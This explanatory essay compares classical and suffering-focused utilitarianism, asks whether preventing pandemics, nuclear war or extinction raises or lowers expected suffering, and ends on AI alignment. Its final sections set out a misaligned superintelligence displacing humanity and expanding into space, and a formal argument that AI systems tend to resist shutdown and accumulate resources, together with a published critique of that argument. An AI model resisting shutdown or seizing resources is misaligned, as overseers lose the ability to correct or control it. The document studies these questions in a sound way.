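The disagreement is sharpest over a flawed paradise, in which 99 per cent of people are blissful and 1 per cent are in constant misery. If the two feelings are equally intense, every hundred people add 99 − k to the value of the future, where k is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian, who sets k at 1, considers this future close to paradise. If k is 99, it is no better than extinction, and if k is 1,000, it is far worse. A strict negative utilitarian would rank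 it close to astronomical suffering, and would consider a flawless paradise equal in value to a universe without sentient life.

The four futures are deliberately simple. Business as usual is unlikely to last very long, and technology that could keep a small paradise stable could probably also make it large. Most futures with a great deal of suffering would also contain some happiness, so it matters whether someone prevents the suffering by removing its cause or by preventing the whole future.

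### Torture and drab lives

Supporters of suffering-focused views often appeal to what classical utilitarianism implies about large populations. Parfit pointed out that, on classical utilitarianism, for any population of at least ten billion excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's Very Repugnant Conclusion adds people in torment to the larger population.

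Suppose the first world contains ten billion people with a welfare of +100 each, for a total of one trillion. The second contains 100 billion people in agony at −100 each and 12 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living at +1 each. Its total is −10 trillion plus 12 trillion, or two trillion, so a classical utilitarian has to call it the better world. An exchange rate above one, which gives suffering more weight than happiness, does not avoid the problem. At 1,000 to one, the second world would still be better if it had slightly more than 10,000 trillion lives barely worth living.

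Lexical views are consistent with the Perfection Dominance Principle. Under this principle, a world where everybody flourishes and nobody suffers is never worse than a world where great numbers of beings experience nothing but agony, no matter who else lives in the second world. Any fixed exchange rate between happiness and suffering violates the principle, because enough happiness among the second world's other inhabitants would make that world better.

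But the principle goes further than rejecting the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because it also applies if the other people in the second world have superb lives rather than drab ones. Someone could think that trillions of superb lives can make up for torture but trillions of drab ones can't, and so reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion without relying on the principle.

Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* seems to support the stronger claim. Omelas is a blissful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and some citizens leave when they learn this. Many readers admire them. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) doubts that this is because no amount of happiness can outweigh the child's suffering. Leaving doesn't help the child, so those who leave are probably refusing to take part in a wrong. Mogensen does not have the same reaction to a case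 where the child lives in a distant country, the city's happiness does not depend on the child's misery, and rescuing the child would require destroying that happiness.

He offers a more rigorous argument for a lexical threshold view, based on two premises that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
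2. However many good lives we add to the world, and however good they are, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the result worse than adding nobody. This is true even if each of those lives is only slightly bad.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

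If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, as the first premise holds, then so is a single tortured life. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then two would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion, which contradicts the premise. The same reasoning works for any other number in place of a million. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of good lives. Since one tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, it outweighs the good lives too.

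Mogensen does not say that we should accept this conclusion. Someone could reject the first premise and accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Or they could reject the second and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones outweighs them. Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable helps much less, because the two premises still imply that some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness.

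This matters for extinction because the future may contain so many people. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number is 10^28. Each person's chance of living a tortured life would have to be below one in 10^18 to keep the expected number of such lives below ten billion. A proponent of a threshold view could set the threshold so high that perhaps nobody will ever suffer that much, but the view would then no longer explain why ordinary torture seems impossible to outweigh.

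### Pinpricks, small steps and personal choices

Ord criticises negative utilitarianism at every strength. Strict negative utilitarians would be indifferent if a utopia without suffering lost nearly all its joy, leaving people with only "muzak and potatoes". Lexical negative utilitarians can use happiness to break ties, so they prefer the utopia. But they would have to give up all that joy to prevent someone in the utopia from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn, even though that person would be far worse off as a result. Few people would accept this, and it is a good reason to prefer a threshold that excludes trivial pains.

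A threshold is also hard to reconcile with a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, in which each is barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. Enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so a larger amount should be able to outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a supporter of a threshold has to say that a barely noticeable difference in intensity, one additional pinprick or one tiny improvement in happiness can matter infinitely more than the one before it.

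Supporters of thresholds reply that arguments built from small steps can lead to absurd results elsewhere. Suppose you are about to die and someone offers you a year of happy life. You can then make trades that each double the length of the life you might get but multiply your chance of getting it by 0.99. Each trade looks attractive, but after 1,000 of them you have about a one in 23,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die today. Someone who refuses to go that far must reject at least one trade that looked attractive. This reply does not explain where the threshold for suffering lies, but it makes the lack of an obvious stopping point less damaging.

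Ord also distrusts intuitions about very large numbers. People react similarly to the suffering of a million and the suffering of a billion, a bias known as scope neglect. When they say that no amount of happiness could outweigh Auschwitz, they may be failing to imagine how much happiness billions of people experience. This weakens the case for lexical views, but it also weakens the Very Repugnant Conclusion as an argument against classical utilitarianism, since nobody can picture 12 trillion barely good lives. Scope neglect can also make people underestimate vast suffering.

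Other biases lead people to overvalue happiness. Animals that found life not worth living would leave fewer descendants, so evolution probably favoured a belief that life is good, whether or not it is. People may also value a pleasure mainly because it relieves boredom, hunger or worry, and then mistakenly conclude that it was good in itself.

The objection to negative-leaning utilitarianism that Ord considers most important concerns trade-offs people make for themselves, such as going to the gym or running for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by the effect on their own wellbeing. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the trade has a value of 10 − 15 = −5. A negative-leaning utilitarian who uses this weighting would have to call the trade bad, even though it benefits everyone.

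One possible answer is to use the higher exchange rate only when one person suffers for another's happiness. This fits Popper's remark, which objected especially to outweighing one person's pain with another's pleasure. It would let people accept suffering for their own happiness, and it would change few verdicts about the far future, because those who suffer and those who are happy would mostly be different beings. However, it gives up the idea that suffering always matters more than happiness, and relies instead on the separateness of people's lives, which is hard to define for digital minds that can copy and merge.

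Knutsson (2016) criticises Ord's essay for making strong claims without enough caveats or references to work that disputes them. Ord had written that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. In reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering lists philosophers with negative utilitarian or similar views, including Clark Wolf, Thomas Metzinger and Joseph Mendola. Some hold only similar views, so the list is better evidence that philosophers take such views seriously than that they accept strict negative utilitarianism.

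### What the impossibility theorems show

Every view about populations has some implication that most people find hard to accept. Arrhenius proved this in a series of impossibility theorems, each of which takes a few modest conditions and shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of them. One version has five conditions, which are roughly as follows:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
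2. A small loss to one of the best-off people can be worthwhile if it benefits enough people who are worse off.
3. A large enough number of people gaining greatly can make up for one person's slight loss, however badly off that person is.
4. Adding some number of miserable lives is no better than adding any number of lives worth living.
5. Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

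Classical utilitarianism violates the fifth condition because it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A lexical threshold view violates the third, because a slight loss might push one person's suffering past the threshold, and then no gain to others could make up for it. Critical-level views, which count a life as an improvement only if it is well above the point where it becomes worth living, can conflict with the fourth. They can imply that adding a few tortured people is better than adding many people whose lives are good but fall below the critical level.

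One terrible implication is not enough to refute a view about populations, because every rival view has at least one too. People have to compare how bad the implications are. The theorems do not show that they are equally bad, and someone may reasonably find one condition much easier to give up than another.

They also rely on assumptions about how to measure welfare, including that small steps can connect any two levels. Mogensen describes an alternative called lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life two numbers. The first represents deep and important things such as autonomy or meaning, and the second trivial pleasures and pains. To compare two populations, we add up the first numbers for each, and compare the totals of the second only if the first totals are equal.

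Suppose an excellent life is (10, 0), a tortured life (−10, 0) and a drab life (0, 1). Ten excellent lives total (100, 0), while twenty tortured lives and a trillion drab ones total (−200, 1,000,000,000,000). Because the first number takes priority, the excellent lives are better however many drab ones we add, so this view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It also allows two excellent lives to outweigh one tortured life, so it does not automatically favour extinction.

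A drawback of this view is that it sharply divides what is important from what is trivial. Much then depends on which side of the division animals' lives fall. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10,000 trillion ants, and notes that many animals live so briefly and may be so barely conscious that their lives, if bad, are probably only slightly bad. If so, no number of them could outweigh the best human lives on this view. But an animal or a digital worker whose pain belonged in the first number would count fully, and even a modest population of them could decide whether a future was good.

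### The world destruction objection

Smart made the most famous objection to negative utilitarianism in a 1958 note. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly kill everyone. If people stay alive, some of them will certainly suffer before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Strict negative utilitarianism would make this the ruler's duty, but Smart thought the act would plainly be wicked. He added that a classical utilitarian can explain why by pointing to the happiness the weapon would destroy. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same objection to his own theory three years earlier.

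Popper accepted that the conclusion probably followed, but said he had never intended minimising suffering as a complete test of right and wrong, only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid the duty to end all sentient life by basing negative utilitarianism on needs rather than on pleasure and pain. A view that counts frustrated preferences also gives the ruler a reason not to kill, since most of the victims want to go on living. But killing them would prevent all their future frustrations and those of their descendants, which might add up to more than the frustration of their wish to live.

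Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism faces a parallel objection. Suppose the people now alive and their descendants would experience 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Someone could kill them all and replace them with beings who would experience 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. The balance would rise from 90 to 900, so a classical utilitarian would have to accept that the killing was right. A negative utilitarian would reject this replacement because it increases suffering tenfold, but would still consider killing everyone without replacing them better than leaving them alive, if that were possible. In another version of Knutsson's argument, classical utilitarianism implies that someone should wipe out a paradise with no suffering to make room for slightly more happiness.

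Both objections involve actions that would rarely, if ever, produce the best results. Anyone who tried to end all suffering by killing people would probably fail, and would make the world more violent. Even if they killed every human, suffering would continue in nature and might grow again with another civilisation. Supporters of suffering-focused views also argue that cooperating with people who have other values rules out such violence. Knutsson accepts that these practical points do not fully answer either objection, because under each theory the killing would still be right if it produced the best result.

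He finds killing by the classical utilitarian harder to defend, since people already accept some killing to prevent harm, such as shooting an attacker or putting down a badly injured animal. These comparisons are weak because the attacker is responsible for the danger and the animal has no hope of recovery, while most of the ruler's victims are neither dangerous nor in agony. Still, classical utilitarians also need to explain why replacing people is wrong. They can say that at least something valuable would continue, but this is unlikely to comfort the people being replaced.

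Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism. He has proposed new objections that he thinks have no such counterparts, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that they do.

If Knutsson's parallel holds, Smart's ruler example is no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, though it may be a reason to reject both. On both theories, an action is right whenever it has the best outcome. Mogensen points out that we cannot work out what to do from a ranking of outcomes alone. A person can think an empty universe would be better than one full of torture and still believe that nobody may kill to bring it about, just as a doctor can think five survivors are better than one and still refuse to kill a patient for the organs.

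## Does preventing pandemics and nuclear war raise or lower expected suffering?

Work to prevent pandemics and nuclear war could raise or lower expected suffering, depending on what would happen if it failed. All civilisation might end, but other outcomes are possible. Expected suffering doesn't count happiness, so it is the measure a strict negative utilitarian would use. People who also value happiness will usually view preventing extinction more favourably.

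The case against prevention is that if humans die out and leave no successors, nobody from Earth will settle other stars and cause suffering there. By this reasoning, preventing a pandemic or nuclear war raises expected suffering because it makes a spacefaring civilisation more likely. But survivors of a disaster might rebuild, and another species might settle space instead. Humans might also relieve more suffering than they cause, either on other worlds or among Earth's wild animals.

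### Survivors and recovery

A nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic super-eruption would probably kill most of its victims indirectly. Rozendal writes that dust and ash could block sunlight for years, causing year-round frosts and widespread famine. Some people could still live on fish, stored food or edible mushrooms, and a genetically diverse group of survivors could begin to rebuild. Most of the scholars he cites think that even a fairly small group has a reasonable chance of restoring at least part of civilisation, given enough time. An engineered virus is more dangerous in this respect, because it might leave too few people for a viable population.

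After talking to researchers who had looked into how civilisation might recover, one supporter of suffering-focused ethics estimated that a large-scale pandemic or nuclear war has about an 80 to 93 per cent chance of only delaying space colonisation rather than preventing it. This was an informal judgement by someone who had not studied the matter in detail. The main doubt was whether an extreme disaster might kill everyone outright, rather than whether survivors would rebuild.

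The delay itself hardly matters on a cosmic scale. Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that measure, a civilisation that took 10,000 years to rebuild would lose less than 0.001 per cent of its potential.

According to the source of the recovery estimate, preventing all such disasters would make space colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely. This holds only if a disaster would otherwise have happened. If the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent, preventing it raises the probability of colonisation by at most one or two percentage points.

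The estimate does not come with a break-even point, but simple arithmetic provides one. Let our own civilisation, if it avoids disaster, cause one unit of suffering on average. After a disaster, a technological civilisation recovers with probability r and then causes x units on average. Expected suffering after the disaster is therefore r × x, and preventing the disaster lowers expected suffering when:

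r × x > 1

| Chance of recovery (r) | How bad a recovered civilisation must be (x) for prevention to reduce suffering |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 2 times as bad as ours |
| 80% | More than 1.25 times |
| 93% | More than 1.08 times |
| 99% | More than 1.01 times |

The calculation assumes that suffering stops if nobody recovers, so it leaves out wild animals and other civilisations. It also leaves out the suffering of the disaster's victims, which would be terrible but tiny compared with what could happen across many galaxies. The chance of the disaster does not appear because it affects the size of the result but not its sign. If r is 80 per cent and x is 1, preventing a disaster that was certain to happen adds 0.2 units of suffering, and preventing one with a 10 per cent chance adds 0.02.

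If nearly every disaster leaves people who will rebuild, a recovered civilisation needs to cause only slightly more suffering than ours for prevention to lower expected suffering. If an engineered virus had an even chance of killing everyone, preventing it would lower expected suffering only if the descendants of any survivors would cause more than twice as much suffering as we would.

### Would a rebuilt civilisation be worse?

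The main reason to expect a worse civilisation after a global catastrophe is that hardship and disorder have often gone together with cruelty. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes the long decline in violence partly to strong governments, trade and literacy, and a catastrophe would damage all three. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that the present is an unusually promising period of social progress. Nobody understands the causes of this progress well enough to be confident that it would happen again.

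However, it would be the survivors' descendants who settled other stars, perhaps thousands of years later, and by then they might be rich and peaceful again. Harsh values would have to last until the new civilisation built the technology to lock them in. This could happen if, for example, a religion founded after the catastrophe taught that most people deserve punishment and remained dominant. But the long history of moral drift before modern technology suggests that many of the survivors' values would fade.

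Christiano thinks that if civilisation were destroyed and rebuilt, it would recover "most of Earth's altruistic potential". As Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain, he expects any society that keeps reflecting on its values to reach good ones, and he is willing to give up moral judgements peculiar to himself. People who think our concern for animals or strangers arose by luck have less reason to agree with him.

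Rozendal suggests judging whether a second attempt would go better or worse by looking for turning points where humanity clearly took the right or wrong path. People should fear a second attempt if history contains many lucky escapes, but might welcome one if it contains many obvious mistakes. He finds it very hard to identify either, and concludes that nobody should expect a recovered civilisation to be much better or worse than ours. This puts x near 1, although failing to find such turning points is weak evidence that they don't exist.

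The survivors would also have less coal and oil, so they would probably develop more slowly and be poorer at each level of technology. They might have longer to think before they built anything as powerful as advanced AI, or they might become more conformist in that time. Scarcity could also lead to war and then to an arms race in AI. It is hard to say which of these effects would be strongest. If competition ends up determining the future regardless of anyone's values, x would again be close to 1.

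Since x is an average, rare but terrible outcomes can raise it. If a nuclear war had a 5 per cent chance of doubling future suffering and otherwise left it unchanged, x would be 1.05. It would also be 1.05 if the war had a 0.5 per cent chance of making future suffering eleven times as great.

A worked example from 2013 assumes that a nuclear war makes the future 5 per cent worse if civilisation survives it, and that for every war that ends technological progress for good, 40 others do great damage without ending it. Preventing all 41 wars would allow one more civilisation to cause one unit of suffering, but would prevent 40 × 0.05 = 2 units in the other futures. On these numbers, prevention reduces expected suffering. In the original calculation the two effects cancel exactly, but it applies the chance that a civilisation would reach space to only one side of the comparison.

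The evidence gives some reason to think x is above 1, but does not show whether it is above 1.08, let alone 1.25. The source of the recovery estimate also considers a rebuilt civilisation more likely than not to be worse, but tentatively concludes that the difference would be too small to offset the greater chance of colonisation.

### Disasters without a collapse

Many disasters would not destroy civilisation, even temporarily. A pandemic might kill hundreds of millions of people while leaving governments, factories and laboratories in place. Rozendal calls this global disruption and thinks it would be very bad for the long-term future on a wide range of moral views. It could reverse social progress, help authoritarian regimes take power, make it harder to regulate dangerous technologies and increase conflict between states.

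If disruption makes the future worse, preventing it reduces expected suffering without making space colonisation much more likely, since a disrupted civilisation would probably reach space anyway. If a recovered civilisation would be exactly as bad as ours, preventing a disaster reduces expected suffering when the chance of disruption, multiplied by the extra suffering it would cause, is greater than the chance of extinction. The table shows how bad disruption must be for this to hold.

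| Relative chances of extinction, collapse with recovery, and disruption | How much disruption must add to future suffering |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | More than 100% |
| 1 : 2 : 4 | More than 25% |
| 1 : 10 : 100 | More than 1% |
| 1 : 100 : 10,000 | More than 0.01% |

The last two rows reflect a common pattern in which small events far outnumber large ones, as ordinary storms outnumber great hurricanes. Rozendal does not claim to know whether global disasters follow this pattern. Civilisation might instead be fragile, so that a shock either does little or causes collapse. Disruption would then be only slightly more likely than collapse, and if few societies recovered from a collapse, extinction would be nearly as likely as collapse.

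His case that disruption is harmful also depends on how the present compares with the alternatives. He argues that random shocks tend to make things worse if the world has more ways to get worse than to get better. If our current course is already leading towards vast suffering, a shock might improve it. Shocks can also have mixed effects. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and began the nuclear age, but it also led governments to found the United Nations and adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Even so, few people would expect another world war to make governments more careful with AI or kinder to digital minds.

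Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing global catastrophes short of extinction has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction itself. This figure does not measure suffering, so people who expect a surviving civilisation to do more harm than good cannot simply adopt it. If the relative sizes did carry over, preventing lesser catastrophes would offset only about half the harm they see in preventing extinction.

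### Other colonisers

As Forethought's estimates suggest, human extinction might leave space open to another species from Earth or to aliens. (An AI that killed everyone could also colonise space, which is why this risk needs separate treatment.)

Let p be the probability that others settle space if humans die out, and let y be the suffering they would cause, compared with one unit for a human civilisation. Expected suffering after extinction is then p × y units. Preventing extinction lowers expected suffering only if y is greater than 1/p, a condition that a critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz has also stated. The break-even condition for recovery has the same form, with the survivors' descendants in place of a different species. If p is 50 per cent, the other colonisers would have to cause more than twice as much suffering as humans would.

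Latecomers would also be able to reach less space. A new species on Earth would probably need millions of years to match our technology, and aliens might need billions to arrive. Meanwhile, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest lowering p to account for this. If latecomers could reach only 80 per cent as much space, a probability of 50 per cent would count as 40 per cent, and they would have to cause more than 2.5 times as much suffering as we would in the same volume.

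Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people should prefer human colonisation because the values we would hold after careful thought probably depend partly on human culture and brains. They infer that anyone pessimistic about humans should be at least as pessimistic about the alternatives. But a species that cared less about suffering than humans do could still cause less of it if it had less interest in creating minds.

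Their own model allows for this. Suppose humans would create 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and other colonisers would have half that ratio, 5 to 1. If the others created the same total of 11 units, about 1.8 would be suffering. If they created half that total, about 0.9 would be suffering, slightly less than under humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other species to create fewer of the things we care about, so pessimists should not assume that y is above 1.

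Humans are the only species known to have built a civilisation. We have extended concern from our own tribes to strangers and, to some extent, to animals, but we have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Evolution would probably give other intelligent species a similar drive to survive and spread. They might also develop impartial kindness if it grows out of cooperation, but would be less likely to if it depends on unusual events in human history. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that a civilisation of intelligent ants might coordinate better than humans and so avoid some of our mistakes, but they consider such reasoning too specific to be reliable.

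The probability of replacement is just as uncertain. Complex life may be so rare that no aliens will ever come, although some models predict that they will. The probability also depends on how humans die out. A virus that killed only humans would spare the animals from which a new civilisation could evolve, such as apes, elephants and crows, but an asteroid large enough to kill every human might also kill most of them.

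Even replacements no worse than humans weaken the case against prevention. To include them, we add the suffering they would cause if the survivors of a disaster never recovered, so the break-even condition becomes:

r × x + (1 − r) × p × y > 1

If p is 50 per cent and y is 1, the required value of x falls from 1.25 to about 1.13 when the chance of recovery is 80 per cent, and from 1.08 to about 1.04 when it is 93 per cent. But if neither the recovered civilisation nor the replacements would be worse than ours, the left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so replacement makes prevention less harmful but not beneficial.

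### Suffering elsewhere in the universe

Humans might also relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe through what Pearce calls cosmic rescue missions. He gives this possibility as a reason why even negative utilitarians should want humanity to survive. In a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he argues that only humans or their superintelligent successors could end cruelty throughout the living world and look after the whole region of space they can reach.

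Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to estimate whether this good might outweigh the harm. Their numbers, which they call wild guesses, concern the resources that future people will spend either on improving the world by our considered values or on making it worse by them:

1. People will spend 40 times as much on improving it as on making it worse.
2. There is a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about.
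3. If it does, people will spend 25 per cent of the improving resources on relieving what is bad, and the rest on creating good things.
4. A unit of resources creates as much that is bad as it could relieve.

On these assumptions, future people spend about 2.5 per cent of the resources on creating bad things. They spend 20% × 25% × 97.5%, or about 5 per cent, on relieving bad things that already exist. Colonisation would therefore relieve about twice as much as it created.

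The same critic accepts the other numbers but considers a ratio of 40 to 1 too optimistic and allows 10 to 1 at most, because people who spread through space will probably want there to be more life. They might therefore help an alien population by making it larger, and so increase its suffering. At 10 to 1, people use 10 per cent of the resources to create bad things and only 20% × 25% × 90% = 4.5 per cent to relieve them, so colonisation causes more than twice as much harm as it relieves. It relieves more harm than it causes only if the ratio is above about 20 to 1.

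No evidence clearly favours 40 to 1 over 10 to 1, and both ratios compare only deliberate efforts to do good or harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that what people do for their own benefit has no effect, on average, on the beings already in the universe, and the calculation leaves out any new suffering these actions might cause. Yet a civilisation could create vast suffering in workers and simulations that nobody meant to harm. Including even a modest amount of this accidental suffering could reverse the favourable result.

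Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figure of 5 per cent is also an upper bound, because people might run out of existing suffering to relieve before they had used the resources. There are no suffering animals near other stars, as far as anyone knows. The estimate also covers stranger possibilities, such as finding that basic physical processes can feel, or that humans can bargain with distant civilisations without meeting them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the value lies in discoveries nobody has yet imagined.

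Such discoveries could also reveal new ways to cause harm. Tomasik worries that people who came to believe physics itself was sentient would try to make it livelier, whereas he would want less of it. A general expectation of moral progress is some reason to think people would use new discoveries well, but it does not show that survival would reduce suffering overall.

### Wild animals left on Earth

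If a pandemic killed every human, wild animals would go on suffering, and their numbers would probably rise as forests grew back over farms and cities. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that humans have so far affected wild animals mainly by destroying their habitats, which reduces their populations, and they expect this to continue as the human population grows. People already vaccinate some wild animals against rabies, and they might one day also improve the lives of the animals that remain.

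If humans stayed on Earth forever, survival might therefore reduce suffering, provided that most wild animals have bad lives. Animal farming would add suffering, but there are far fewer farmed animals than wild ones, and farming might end. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most views that judge the future by welfare would favour preventing extinction in this case, though someone who thinks wild animals live well would object to the loss of their habitats.

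However, people might not help wild animals, even if they could do so cheaply, because they want to leave nature alone. Even some ethical vegetarians feel this way. Governments may also want to restore forests to store carbon, which would increase the number of animals living in them.

Space colonisation could easily outweigh any benefit to the animals on Earth. The critic who proposed the ratio of 10 to 1 argues this by imagining a one in a million chance that humans will spread wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets, or run simulations on the same scale. He concludes that human survival would then lead to more expected wild-animal suffering than extinction would. But a one in a million chance of a million Earths adds, in expectation, only one Earth's worth of suffering. If humans also ended all wild-animal suffering on our own planet, expected suffering would be the same whether humans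 survived or went extinct.

His conclusion does follow if humans would end only part of the suffering on Earth. If they ended half of it, expected suffering would be one and a half Earths' worth after survival and one Earth's worth after extinction. It also follows if the chance of spreading wildlife is higher than one in a million. At one in 100,000, spreading wildlife would add ten Earths' worth of expected suffering. One in a million is a very low probability for something that some people already regard as a moral duty, so wild animals on Earth are a weak reason to think that survival reduces suffering.

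### Different kinds of prevention

The effect on expected suffering also depends on what the work involves. Building shelters or storing food so that survivors can restart civilisation mainly raises r. If r rises from 80 to 81 per cent and x is 1.2, expected suffering after a disaster rises by 0.012 units, minus any suffering that replacements would have caused. The increase is larger if the rebuilt civilisation would be worse. However, some of the same measures could reduce suffering. For example, new ways to grow food without sunlight might prevent civilisation from collapsing, or allow people to rebuild with more of their institutions intact.

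Efforts to prevent wars between great powers look better, because most such wars would leave survivors and peace might also make the development of AI safer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that broad work on international cooperation promotes stability directly. Narrower projects, such as limiting the spread of nuclear weapons or monitoring dangerous viruses, probably have smaller and less certain effects on cooperation, though they may reduce extinction risk more per unit of effort. Anyone who supports these projects mainly because they encourage cooperation might do better to promote cooperation itself.

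Preventing engineered pandemics is the least promising case if expected suffering is the only concern. Tomasik once thought reducing catastrophic risks was plausibly good even for pure negative utilitarians. He became less hopeful because some risks, such as the malicious use of biotechnology, seemed to have a significant chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of causing only chaos and conflict. He stopped supporting work on extinction risks other than AI and recommended projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

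Uncertainty about a rebuilt civilisation means that many of these projects could either raise or lower expected suffering. With a 93 per cent chance of recovery and no replacements, preventing a disaster adds 0.07 units of suffering if x is 1 and removes about 0.07 if x is 1.15. Nobody can estimate x precisely enough to tell those cases apart. This uncertainty does not justify letting a disaster happen. A disaster would kill vast numbers of people, and almost every moral view condemns allowing one. But someone whose priority is reducing future suffering will probably find better opportunities in work that changes how a surviving civilisation behaves.

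## Why might aligning AI reduce suffering when other work against extinction does not?

Preventing a pandemic mainly affects whether a civilisation reaches space. Aligning AI could also affect what that civilisation does when it gets there. For this reason, some people with suffering-focused views support alignment work while expecting little from other work against extinction. Their argument has five premises:

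1. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would end technological development on Earth, but a misaligned superintelligence that displaced humanity would continue it.
2. Such an AI would gather resources whatever its goal, and most resources are in space.
3. It would create minds that suffer wherever they helped even slightly, because nothing in its goals would count against doing so.
4. An AI with humane values would accept some costs to avoid causing suffering.
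5. Alignment work makes it more likely that the AI systems shaping the future have humane values.

If all five are true, alignment work reduces expected suffering. Preventing a pandemic may add a spacefaring civilisation to a universe that would otherwise have had none, whereas aligning AI replaces one spacefaring civilisation with another that takes more care to avoid suffering. For example, a humane AI might run fewer or less detailed simulations, or build slightly less efficient robots that are happy most of the time. It would not need to feel sympathy, as long as avoiding suffering was one of its goals.

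### Would technology carry on without humans?

Most disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild, so space colonisation is likely in the end after a pandemic, just as it is after an AI takeover. The difference is who would colonise space. After a pandemic it would be the survivors' human descendants, who might cause about as much suffering as we would, whereas an AI with unrelated goals could cause far more or far less.

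An AI also has to be very capable to keep running without people. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) expects simple AI systems to depend on the human economy for a long time, because they need things like electricity, cooling and buildings. If such a system helped somebody make a virus that killed everyone, it would stop working soon after the power stations did, and the result would be the same as after any other pandemic that left no survivors.

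Let q be the probability that a misaligned AI that has displaced humanity goes on to settle space, m the suffering it would cause there, and h the suffering that humans with an aligned AI would cause. If suffering stops when the AI does not expand, alignment lowers expected suffering when:

q × m > h

This condition has the same form as the break-even condition for recovery after a pandemic. If a misaligned AI has a 90 per cent chance of expanding, alignment reduces expected suffering only if the AI's expansion would cause more than about 1.11 times as much suffering as human expansion. If the AI is certain to expand and would cause the same amount of suffering as humans, alignment makes no difference to total suffering.

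### Would a misaligned AI gather resources?

The premise about resources rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means are useful for almost any goal. An AI trying to prove theorems and an AI trying to make paperclips could both use more energy and computers, and neither could achieve much once switched off. On this reasoning, we can predict that an AI will expand even if we don't know its goals.

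Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He does not dispute that power is useful, but denies that the most alarming claim follows from this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might similarly value resources without being willing to give up everything else for them.

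Most attempts to prove a stronger result build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The power of a state s measures how much reward the agent could expect to collect from there by acting as well as possible:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total reward from the best plan that starts in s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is, and E is an average over the rewards that the states might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient.

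Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of distributing rewards among states, a state that offers more options has at least as much power. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can stay in whichever of two states it prefers. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways, and shutting down is best only in the two where it has the highest reward. Turner and colleagues infer that AI systems will tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that they will also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

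Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of ten connected states with no exit, where the agent only counts sheep. Ten of the twelve states are now in Dreamland, so the highest reward is there in ten out of every twelve distributions. By the same reasoning, most AI systems would enter Dreamland and stay there, which would give engineers an easy way to make them harmless. If a sensible AI would instead notice that counting sheep in ten places is no better than shutting down in one, then we cannot predict its behaviour by counting states, and the original result gives little reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

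He also doubts that the other ways of distributing rewards reveal much about a real agent. Somebody who helps an old lady across the street would rob her instead if we swapped the values they attach to helping and robbing. It does not follow that they could easily have become a robber, since their upbringing made the swapped values unlikely. Training should similarly make some goals much more likely than others in an AI.

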